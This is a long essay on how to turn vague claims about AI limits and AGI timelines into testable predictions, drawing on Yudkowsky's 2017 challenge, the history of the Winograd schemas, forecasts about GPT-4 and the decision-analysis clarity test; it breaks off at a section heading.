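# Testing claims about what AI systems will soon be unable to do

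## The dispute over timelines and the trouble with vague claims

An AI timeline is a forecast of how long AI will take to reach some world-changing level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. People with short timelines expect AGI within a few years, while those with long timelines expect it to take a decade or more. Timelines matter for planning because, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, founding a research field or finishing a doctorate is worthwhile only if there is time for it.

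Ord takes up an observation by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, that the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, "short" meant roughly ten to twenty years, and "long" meant that nobody could foresee AGI within thirty. Many people with long timelines now say ten or twenty years, which used to count as short.

### Two forecasts from 2026

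The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, is an example of the short-timelines side. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. This means AI that equals or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of cognitive work, a milestone that the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls "AGI". Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody slowing it on purpose.

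The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. It reports a survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others in April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Without that assumption, the probabilities are lower. Someone who held all these median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25).

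The two groups answered somewhat different questions, as is common in surveys about AGI. The experts require only the skill of a very good professional, while the AI Futures Project requires that of the best in the world, yet the experts' date is about two decades later. Their definition also requires a product on sale, a capped cost and agreement from a majority of the panel, any of which could add years. The experts also answered before the evidence of autumn 2026 was available. Even so, differences in wording and timing seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Those who expect short timelines also disagree among themselves. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, while Lifland and his co-authors think it likely.

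### Why waiting settles little

Waiting for AGI would show who is right, but Ord objects that the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will be left. People who must decide now can't use an answer that comes in 2050, and if those who expect AGI soon are right, an answer in 2027 would come too late for anyone to prepare.

People may also disagree about whether the event has happened. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Its edge looks sharp from the valley, but climbers who enter it meet gradually thickening haze and cannot say at which step they went in. He notes that a piece in *Nature* argued in February that frontier AI deserved the name AGI, though he would set the bar higher. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, shows how this vagueness affects a forecast. Benaich grades his own predictions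 strictly each year. Of last year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The last of his nine new predictions is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it comes without a definition, so there is nothing to grade it by.

A third difficulty is that honest forecasts spread over many years. Ord reproduces the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, held before the November update. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AGI, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. If 2028 had ended without AGI, that outcome would have been one he had thought 73% likely. Someone with long timelines would have thought it more likely still, but not by enough for it to be strong evidence in favour of their forecast over his.

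Forecasters also revise their forecasts before anyone can score them. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, was suggesting around 2030 by May 2026, and had moved to 2028 or 2029 by October. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. It is right to revise a forecast on new evidence, but doing so means the December estimate will never be tested on its own.

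Outsiders also cannot simply defer to the experts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable.

New evidence has not settled the dispute either. On 5 November 2026 METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a review of internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the review concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The review was the largest single reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates. In the same month the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally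 to argue the opposite. He reads the data as showing that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the difference is growing. Until the two sides agree on a measurement in advance, each can keep citing the figures that support its view.

### Claims about the next few years

The two sides do have beliefs about the near future, and those can collide sooner. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, names four uncertainties that divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from people who think it 15 to 25 years away:

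- how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people;
- whether today's models lack some crucial ability, such as original insight or learning from few examples, that present methods can hardly train;
- whether training on work that a computer can check automatically, such as code, also makes models better at work with no such check, such as running a small business;
- whether automating AI research would speed up progress much while computer chips stay scarce.

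Someone who believes that AI lacks a crucial ability, and will lack it for another decade, should expect this to show in something that the systems of next year and the year after still fail to do. That expectation is a limit claim, meaning a claim that AI will not be able to do a stated thing by a stated date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once asked a panel directly for such claims. A span of one to three years suits them because people learn the answer while they can still act on it. The two sides also disagree about this period, since people with short timelines expect most of the barriers to fall during it and people with long timelines expect many to remain.

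Wiblin describes a test by Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI on real businesses, which put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm. The system hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them, and in two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin writes that his view of AGI would change a great deal if Andon Labs' AI-run shops ever made a profit in competition with human managers. Someone who expects AGI to take longer could turn this into a testable claim that no AI will run a shop at a profit against such competition before the end of 2028.

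### What makes a claim refutable

Many claims about the limits of AI are less clear than the café example. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, observes that confident people tend to say "AIs can never reason" and avoid saying "An AI system will never beat a human at Go". The Go claim can be tested because every game has a result, and one win by a machine proves the claim false, whatever anyone thinks about intelligence. No comparable event would disprove the claim about reasoning. A sceptic who is shown an AI's correct proof can answer that the system imitated proofs it had seen, and that real reasoning is something else. The sceptic may be right, but nobody said beforehand what observable behaviour would count as real reasoning.

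Carlini criticizes both skeptics and enthusiasts for making vague claims. Enthusiasts say that AIs will be "as smart as PhDs" instead of predicting that an AI will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley, which it might fail.

Even the Go sentence is too vague to bet on. "A human" might be a beginner, and programs beat beginners long before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. "Never" sets no end date, so the claim could be proved false but never confirmed. "No program will beat a top professional in an even match by 31 December 2015" could be judged right or wrong by New Year's Day. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel similarly specific questions, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

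### Forecasts, benchmarks, time horizons and odds

A probability forecast gives the chance that something will happen by a certain date, such as a 30% chance that an AI-run café makes a profit by the end of 2028. A single outcome seldom shows that such a forecast was wrong, but over many forecasts, about three in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 30% chance should happen. Carlini wants numbers because they distinguish someone who was confidently wrong from someone who was guessing. Numbers also let forecasters notice when a result is surprising. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7, so they changed their dates and began looking for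 the fault in the model. Outsiders can also use recorded numbers to compare groups of forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most, while the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic.

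A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems, or systems from different years, take the same test. Vending-Bench 2, for instance, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and the score is the money it has at the end. Wiblin reports that models used to finish with about $1,000 and a year later finished with about $10,000. The benchmark's makers think a good human player would finish with more than $60,000.

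METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, then has AI models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance on a task that would take a professional two hours, however long the model itself takes. Wiblin says the horizon has doubled about every four months since mid-2024, which is an eightfold increase per year. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Horizons are much shorter at a stricter success rate. At 80%, METR's figure in May for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

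Bettors usually express probabilities as odds. Odds of 3:1 against an event mean three chances that it doesn't happen for every one that it does, so its probability is 1/4, or 25%. In general, odds of *a*:*b* against correspond to a probability of *b*/(*a* + *b*). Someone who stakes $1 on the event at 3:1 wins $3 if it happens and loses the dollar if it doesn't. If the probability is 25%, the bettor expects to break even, because 0.25 × $3 equals 0.75 × $1. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that should want the bet, and anyone who thinks it is less likely should want the other side.

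### What a good test needs

A claim that AI systems will still be unable to do a task on a stated date is a good test of the larger dispute if the claim will be clearly true or false on that date, the task has a real link to the ability in dispute, and the two sides expect different results.

"AGI 2027" is a poor test because it has no definite answer. Whether a machine can beat the Go champion does have one, but it turned out to be only weakly connected to the dispute. A machine won, and people still argue about whether machines reason. Vending-Bench 2 has some of the same weakness. According to Wiblin, the best strategy is to talk suppliers into handing over stock almost free and to sell only high-margin items such as family-sized Doritos, so a model could master the game and still be bad at running a shop.

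The need for people to expect different results is the easiest of these to forget, because a question can be precise and relevant even when everyone expects the same answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, so no likely result could favour one group over the other. When the institute asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public. These forecasts differ enough that a check at the end of 2028 would be worthwhile. Wiblin applies the same reasoning to his own expectations. The continued doubling of the time horizon impressed him, but he had expected it, so he didn't include it in his reasons for shortening his timelines.

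## Asking for the least impressive thing AI will not do

At a conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers was agreeing that AGI was very far off, though two of the panellists stayed quiet. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident AI could not achieve in the next two years.

After a silence, two panellists replied, more tentatively than the panel had spoken about the coming decades. They named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns. Programs had recently scored somewhere between 50 and 60% on the schemas, and the panellist who named them felt "quite confident" that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years.

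Yudkowsky told the story in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay announced in the *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He didn't name the conference, but it was probably the one at Asilomar, California, that January. The programme in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists a panel on 7 January about whether and when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky mentions that Hassabis was present, and Hassabis was one of the speakers. Yudkowsky also appears in the group photograph. If this was the panel, the two years ended in January 2019.

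### What became of the Winograd prediction

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test of understanding in 2010 and named them after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in 1972.

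The test takes one sentence from each pair at random and offers two possible answers. A program that guesses will get about 50%, while people get more than 90% in most studies. Simple tricks do no better than guessing. A program that always picks the nearer noun, for instance, will be right for one version and wrong for the other. The rules also forbid pairs that a program could solve through word association, such as one about a racecar passing a bus because it was going "fast".

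Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the history of the test, and several of the people who built it are among the co-authors. These are the scores that matter for the prediction:

| Date | Score | What the program had to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 pronoun problems of a looser kind, at the only contest ever held |
| 2018 | 63.7% | The standard set of 273 sentences |
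| May 2019 | 72.5% | The standard set |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | A variant that asks whether one sentence follows from another |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | The standard set |

*A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) reported the 72.5% and gave 63.7% as the best earlier result. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported the 90.1%. So the panellist appears to have been right, but would have been wrong if the deadline had been one year later.

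Yudkowsky thought in October 2017 that the panellist might already be nervous, because a paper submitted within weeks of the conference had reported about 70%. He probably meant *Cause-Effect Knowledge Acquisition and Neural Association Model* (Liu et al., 2017), which reported 70.0% on "a set of" Winograd problems. According to the 2022 history, this set was a modified version of the standard one, and results of this kind usually came from hand-picked subsets. Another 2017 system that learned from pairs of causes and effects scored only 52.8% on the full set.

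The panellist hadn't said which set counted. This didn't matter when the score was 70%, but people would have argued over a score of 82% on a hand-picked subset. How a test poses its questions can also matter. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020) describes a version whose official baseline program scored 64%, no better than always giving the more common answer. T5, a later model that wrote out the noun the pronoun stood for, scored 94%. T5 was also a stronger model, so the format explains only part of the difference. The panellist did foresee that people might reject a high score because the program cheated, and ruled that out with the words "regardless of the techniques people use".

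In December 2016, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about the same puzzles, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), on whether the next contest would bring significant progress. The 72 forecasters gave this a 33% chance. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in June 2018, probably because the second contest never took place.

The answer about dishes is harder to check because it didn't specify the kitchen, the number of plates or the number of attempts. Whether a robot has since done the task therefore depends on which demonstration one accepts.

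### The argument from the silence

Yudkowsky was more interested in the silence than in the two answers. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who is confident that AGI is decades away needs a model of how AI progresses.
2. A model that can rule out AGI for ten years or more should also rule out some much smaller feats within two.
3. The panel had very little of that kind ready.
4. So the panel's confidence did not come from a model.

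He thinks it came from a wish to sound sober and to dampen hype. He says the same about much of the talk that AGI is near, so the argument isn't meant for one side only. (He later made a bet about AI progress himself, with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.)

As further evidence he cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 121 years. Others, chosen at random, were asked the same about every task. Their forecast reached 50% after 44 years, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. A reader of the essay suggested that the gap arose because the first group had already given dates for several particular jobs, each harder than the last, and may have felt they had to put "all occupations"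 later still. If so, the order of the questions moved the forecast by decades, which suggests that the researchers weren't relying on a worked-out model.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. People asked an unexpected question in front of their colleagues may keep quiet because a wrong answer would embarrass them. Yudkowsky jokes that Hassabis would have set DeepMind to work on anything too easy. He also credits the panellists with realising, once he had asked, how hard the next two years were to predict. Their silence is weak evidence about what they would write down with an afternoon to think. Another reader proposed surveying researchers on the question.

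At least one member of the Asilomar panel has since published something similar. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, summarises a magazine piece in which Etzioni, a sceptic about AI risk, lists signs that would warn him of AGI. They include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. The signs have no dates, so they show what would change his mind but not whether or when he expects to see them.

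The first premise also needs qualifying, because a person can have a model of when AGI will arrive that covers nothing else. Somebody might estimate a 1% chance of AGI each year from how rarely technologies of this size appear. They would then be 90% confident of ten years without it (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90) and have no opinion about dishwashers. Yudkowsky could fairly ask them to justify the 1%.

A model like this also explains why forecasts can stay the same until the event happens. One reader compared it to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is twenty more rolls. So someone who has said every year for twenty years that AGI is "decades away" may have been reasoning correctly each time, even if AGI arrives the next year.

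### Ten tasks at 70%

The second premise also fails, because a person can be unsure whether AI will manage each task and still doubt that it will manage all of them.

Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and a sceptic gives each a 70% chance of arriving within two years. This sceptic can't answer Yudkowsky's question, because being 30% confident that an ability won't arrive is far from being "very confident". But if the ten are independent, meaning that success at some doesn't change the chance of success at the others, the chance of getting all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The sceptic can therefore be 97% confident that AGI won't arrive within two years, yet be unable to name an ability that will be missing.

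The sceptic could still have answered Yudkowsky by listing ten things and predicting, with 97% confidence, that at least one of them would still be undone by AI two years later. The sceptic could also have predicted this of at least two, with 85% confidence. Either prediction would be a proper limit claim, and checking all ten things on a set date could settle it.

All this assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful in AI because one improvement often helps with many tasks. The rows below show how much this matters if the next two years could be fast or slow for AI as a whole. In every row, each task taken alone still has a 70% chance.

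| How the tasks move together | Chance that AI does all ten |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% |
| Even odds of a fast period (90% per task) or a slow one (50% per task) | 17.5% |
| Two chances in three of a fast period (95% per task), one in three of a slow one (20% per task) | 39.9% |
| All succeed or all fail | 70% |

The second row, for example, is 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰. In the third row, the sceptic can be only 60% confident that at least one item on the list will remain undone, so the reply to Yudkowsky is much weaker.

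The Winograd results suggest that progress on different language tasks is correlated. Programs written specially for the puzzles had made little progress. The rise in 2019 came from general language models trained on huge amounts of text, with some further training on similar puzzles. Sakaguchi and colleagues set records on five benchmarks with one approach, though all five were closely related. Progress in language doesn't necessarily help a robot hold a plate, so progress should be less correlated across a list of very different abilities.

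The length of the list also matters. With a hundred tasks in the third row, the chance that AI does them all drops from 40% to 0.4%. Someone who expects AGI soon must think either that few abilities are missing or that a fast period would make nearly every missing ability almost certain to arrive. Many people with short timelines believe the second, because they expect AI to take over AI research.

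Sceptics who think that today's AI lacks one crucial thing, such as common sense, should expect many correlated failures from that one cause, so they should be able to name a task that AI will not do. But they still have a reason to hesitate, because a program may find a way to do the task without the missing ability. If they are 90% sure that AI will still lack common sense in two years, but think it would have a 30% chance of passing any given test of common sense without it, they can be only 63% confident that AI will fail that test (0.9 × 0.7).

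Yudkowsky gives the best argument for this worry in the same essay. He argues that the first impressive feats machines achieve tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine could play great chess without general intelligence. A sceptic who has learned this lesson will be slow to name a task because of their model of progress, not because they lack one.

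### The question put about GPT-4

In 2022 somebody on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, asked for the least impressive thing that GPT-4 would be unable to do. GPT-4 was the language model that people expected OpenAI to release next, and it came out in March 2023. Many contributors attached probabilities to their answers. Here are six, with what stands in the way of scoring each:

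| What GPT-4 will be unable to do | Confidence | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Play an unfamiliar board game, about as complex as chess, as well as an average person who is also new to it | About 90% | Needs a new game and human beginners |
| Reverse short strings of English text | 65% | No length or pass rate |
| Answer correctly when asked for today's date | 90% | The software around the model may supply the date |
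| Reliably count how often a word occurs in a sentence, except perhaps for single-digit numbers | Over 60% | Few sentences use a word ten times |
| Recognise a letter, number or figure drawn with keyboard characters | About 85% | No set of drawings or pass rate |
| Contribute to the core cognitive tasks of AI programming | 95% | No definition of "contribute" or "core" |

The board-game answer is the most careful. Its author specified that the model would get the rules as text (or text and images), excluded any model trained for the task, and said which people to compare it with. It also addresses whether AI can learn from very little experience, which matters to people with long timelines. The drawback is that checking the answer requires running an experiment.

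Reversing strings would be much easier to test. The contributor who predicted failure there had tried GPT-3, the previous model, three times and got garbled text each time, and expected GPT-4 to remain worse at it than an elementary school child. According to a later comment in the thread, GPT-4 was asked to make a word from the letters of "Croatia" and offered "carotid", though "Croatia" has no *d*. That shows GPT-4 still had trouble with spelling, but it doesn't settle the prediction about reversing strings.

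The date answer is a prediction about a product, because a language model has no clock and can know the date only if somebody includes it in the text the model receives. A company could make the prediction false in an afternoon by adding one line of hidden instructions, without changing the model. The less obvious problem with the claim about counting is that its exception for success with single-digit numbers covers almost every sentence that anyone writes.

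Of the six claims, the one about AI programming is the most closely connected to the dispute over timelines and the hardest to judge. A programmer who got working machine-learning code from GPT-4 could call it false. The claim's author could answer that the core of the work is deciding what to build, and the wording is not specific enough to settle who is right.

Other contributors tested GPT-3 before committing to a prediction. One person had predicted trouble with instructions that change the meaning of a word, such as "assume *mouse* means *world*", followed by a question about whether a mouse or a rat is bigger. Another tried this on GPT-3, which answered "mouse" in 2 of 15 attempts with the instruction and "rat" in all 15 attempts without it. As the person who ran the trial pointed out, GPT-3 could already do the task occasionally, so its successor might well do it reliably.

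The most confident answer in the thread, at over 99%, was that GPT-4 would not run at a reasonable speed on a home gaming computer. This was a safe prediction, but it was about the model's size, not its intelligence. The question leads people to answers like this because a good answer has to be both trivial and certain, and oddities of the current technology are often both. GPT-4 has since been superseded, and the best models of 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day.

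### The most impressive thing, and the order of difficulty

A second LessWrong thread asked instead for the most impressive thing that GPT-4 had about a 5% chance of being able to do. "Impressive" meant economically useful, comparable to human experts or strikingly creative, so reversing a long text wouldn't count, even though it would be surprising.

Fixing the probability removes a weakness of Yudkowsky's version, in which "very confident" can mean 65% to one person and 99% to another. A contributor who thinks a feat is too likely has to make it harder until their estimate falls to 5%. One contributor began with a tutor as good as a middling professional in most undergraduate subjects, judged this about 10 to 20% likely, and added the requirement that it also give useful advice on graduate-level research. Someone who answers both questions marks out a range. They expect AI to fail at feats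 above the range and manage those below it, and another forecaster can see where their own range differs.

Two contributors to the thread also ranked the difficulty of problems very differently. One expected an AI to solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, within five years, and saw such a proof as a milestone on the way to AGI. The other, who had a background in mathematics, saw it as a sign that AGI had already arrived, and said that even ten years would be shocking because dominating humanity was probably an easier problem for an AI.

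The blogger nostalgebraist, in *gpt-4 prediction* (2022), objected to the idea of such a ranking. He argued that abilities appear in an order that has little to do with how hard people find them. GPT-3 could translate well between many languages at a smaller size than it needed for fairly simple arithmetic. He also cited tests of many models at different sizes, in which performance on some tasks rose smoothly with size, while on others it stayed at zero and then jumped. The tests also showed that small changes in wording could decide whether a model succeeded.

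He had been tempted to answer the first thread with "Morse code", which no GPT model could yet read. The answer seemed safe and was certainly unimpressive. But he expected some larger model to learn Morse code and had no reason to think that GPT-4 would be too small. He thought nobody would learn anything about GPT-4 or about him whether or not the prediction came true, and he called the whole exercise "frivolous, at best".

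He is right about Morse code, but he had no theory that connected the task to any larger limit, and his own account suggests that a better answer would have one. The panellist who named Winograd schemas may well have had one, since the puzzles' designers believed that nobody could solve them without common sense. That theory could be tested, and it did badly. Kocijan and colleagues admit in their 2022 history that it was a mistake to assume a machine must solve the puzzles in the way people seem to. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the designers in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed the same year that a smart graduate student could solve the puzzles, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than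 chance.

The objection therefore counts against a bare list of things AI can't do. It is weaker against a claim that comes with a reason, because people can then learn something about the reason from the result, even if the task turns out to be much easier than it looked.

Instead of Morse code, nostalgebraist chose a prediction that he thought mattered. He predicted that for at least a year after GPT-4's release, businesses would use it for roughly the same kinds and amounts of work as GPT-3. He deliberately left this imprecise and hoped readers would know what he meant. He later added a test based on OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and especially in 2024. Barring a few odd cases, he said, either that projection or his prediction would come true, but not both. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue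 at $6 billion for 2024. The prediction seems to have failed his test, although revenue also includes what individuals pay for ChatGPT, and his claim was about businesses.

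## Turning a vague limit into a question with a definite answer

Nostalgebraist left his prediction about business use imprecise and trusted readers to know what he meant. That can work among people who already agree, but people on opposite sides of a dispute need an operational definition, which specifies the observation or procedure used to decide whether a word applies. If "fever" means a temperature of at least 38 °C under the tongue, two nurses who disagree about how ill a patient looks will still agree on whether the patient has a fever.

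### The clairvoyant

Decision analysis, the study of how to make choices under uncertainty, has a simple check for whether a question is clear enough. The question passes if an imaginary clairvoyant, who knows the contents of every future newspaper and every instrument reading, could answer it without asking what it means.

Decision analysts usually cite a 1988 article by Ronald Howard, one of the founders of the field, for this "clarity test", but the test is older. It seems to have first appeared in the November 1972 conference version of *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* by Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975). They drew on Howard's work and described how their group at the Stanford Research Institute interviewed experts to turn their judgement into probabilities. Their example was the price of wheat in 1974. To give that price, a clairvoyant would have to ask what kind of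 wheat, how much of it, on which day, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. The clairvoyant could give the closing price of durum wheat at the Chicago exchange on a particular day without asking any of this. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) included the "clairvoyance test" in its glossary.

Howard later added that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgement. The clairvoyant would know every sentence GPT-4 will ever write and its score on every test anyone will ever give it, but couldn't say whether GPT-4 understands the world without first being told what counts as understanding.

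The Stanford group gave two other warnings that apply to AI. One is that experts leave assumptions unstated. A manager who forecasts sales may not think about strikes, price controls or war, and when one of them ruins the forecast he isn't much surprised, because he never felt responsible for predicting it. Someone who forecasts AI progress could feel the same way if a government halts the training of large models. The two sides should write down beforehand whether the claim still stands if that happens.

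The other warning is about quantities the forecaster can influence. An engineer who bets that AI will pass a test and then trains a model on that test is partly deciding the outcome, not only forecasting it.

### The parts of a limit claim

A limit claim needs about nine parts before a clairvoyant could judge it. The prediction about dishes from the 2017 panel had only two of them, a task and a deadline, plus a partial threshold (nothing broken). Here is one way to fill in the rest:

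| Part | The dishwasher claim, filled in |
|---|---|
| Systems that count | Any robot, including laboratory prototypes, with nobody steering it |
| Task | Move every item from a dishwasher to its proper cupboard |
| Conditions and tools | A kitchen new to the robot, 20 mixed items, and one demonstration of where things go |
| Comparison group | An adult who has seen the same demonstration |
| Threshold | Nothing broken or misplaced, in at most three times the adult's time |
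| Number of trials | Ten kitchens, with success in at least nine |
| Date | On or before 7 January 2019 |
| Source of the verdict | A named referee who watches unedited video of all ten trials |
| If the test disappears | The claim is void if nobody runs the trials |

Much of the argument about AI concerns the first and third rows. Carlini addresses them in his forecasting questionnaire by defining an "AI system" as one that may do anything as long as it receives no human input. It can search the web, use a calculator, or write and run programs. Under this definition, a model that reads the date from a clock has answered the question about today's date, whereas the forum's prediction about GPT-4 left open whether that would count. Anyone making a claim about the model alone has to list the tools it may not use.

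The number of trials matters because a system can get lucky or unlucky. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time in the long run has a 15% chance of succeeding in at least nine kitchens out of ten. One that succeeds 90% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding in fewer than nine. If both sides think those risks are too high, they need to test the robot in more kitchens.

People forget the last row most often. Metaculus had to resolve its question about the second Winograd contest as "Ambiguous", probably because the contest never took place. Limit claims carry a further risk, because "no AI has done this" is also true if nobody has tried, so a sceptic could win because an experiment was cancelled.

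### Two forecasts about GPT-4

Shortly before GPT-4 came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published seven "dark predictions" about it in Communications of the ACM. He expected it to have essentially the same architecture as GPT-3 and therefore to lack internal models of how the world works. He wrote that GPT-4 might get better at faking term papers, but "it still won't really understand the world".

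This forecast names the system, and the release of GPT-4 supplies the date. It doesn't specify a task, a threshold, a comparison group, or who or what will judge the result. One of the seven predictions comes closer, saying that reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will remain unreliable. But Marcus adds that GPT-4 will solve many older benchmark items and still make mistakes, particularly in longer and more complex scenarios. This may well describe GPT-4 correctly, but as a test it favours him, because successes on the old items don't count against the prediction, and without a stated failure rate any mistake in a long scenario seems to count for it.

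Another of the seven predictions was much more exact. He predicted that GPT-4 "without external aids" would be unable to beat Meta's program Cicero at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He specified a system, a task, an opponent and a condition about tools. A test would still need a set number of games and a definition of "beat", since Diplomacy has seven players and GPT-4 could finish ahead of Cicero but lose to someone else.

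The claim about understanding could have taken a similar form. For example, Marcus might have predicted that GPT-4, as first sold, would correctly answer fewer than 80 of 100 newly written questions about everyday objects and people, with one attempt at each. Every question would be one that nine in ten adults find easy. He might have refused to make this prediction, arguing that a score of 95 could come from skilful imitation. That would be a reasonable objection to this test, but he would then need to propose another. If no behaviour could count as understanding, the claim isn't a forecast about what GPT-4 will do.

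The computer scientist Cal Newport made a stronger claim in 2024. He had noticed that GPT-4 failed at small problems that require looking ahead. A team at Microsoft had given it the equation 7×4 + 8×8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. A person can see that 7×6 adds the missing 14, but GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. It also struggled with stacking blocks, scheduling shipments and the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of discs between pegs. Newport concluded that language models like GPT-4 will never be able to simulate the future, no matter how large they become or how intensely people train them. He argued that information passes through such a model in only one direction, so it can't go back and explore alternatives.

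A reader objected that this describes only how a model produces a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model then receives its own output as part of the next input, so the process does loop. A user can tell it to write a plan and then follow it, and a programmer can give it functions for storing notes or deleting a failed line of thought. A reply under the post called this terribly inefficient and said that future systems would combine language models with separate planning programs.

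Companies have since built reasoning models, which are language models that they train to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Do these count as models "like GPT-4"? The wording gives support to both sides:

- They are still language models that produce one token at a time, and the extra ability comes largely from training. Newport said that no amount of training would help, so they fall under his claim.
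- Newport's reason was the lack of iteration, and a long written chain is a form of iteration. He could therefore say that they are a different kind of system, perhaps even the kind he recommended.

The first reading fits Newport's words better, because he gave GPT-4 as an example of a system that can't plan even though it too could write out steps. On that reading, his claim now looks false. The best models of 2026 often finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day, which would be very hard without choosing steps for the sake of later ones. Newport could still argue that this isn't "true planning", because he named no result that would demonstrate it.

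A version with a definite answer might have been: "By the end of 2026, no language model that works only by writing text, without a separate search program, will solve 90 of 100 new block-stacking puzzles that each need at least 20 moves." The phrase "works only by writing text" includes reasoning models. To exclude them, the claim could have required the model to answer at once, with no intermediate steps. People with different views about architecture would give the two claims different odds.

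### The claim about jokes

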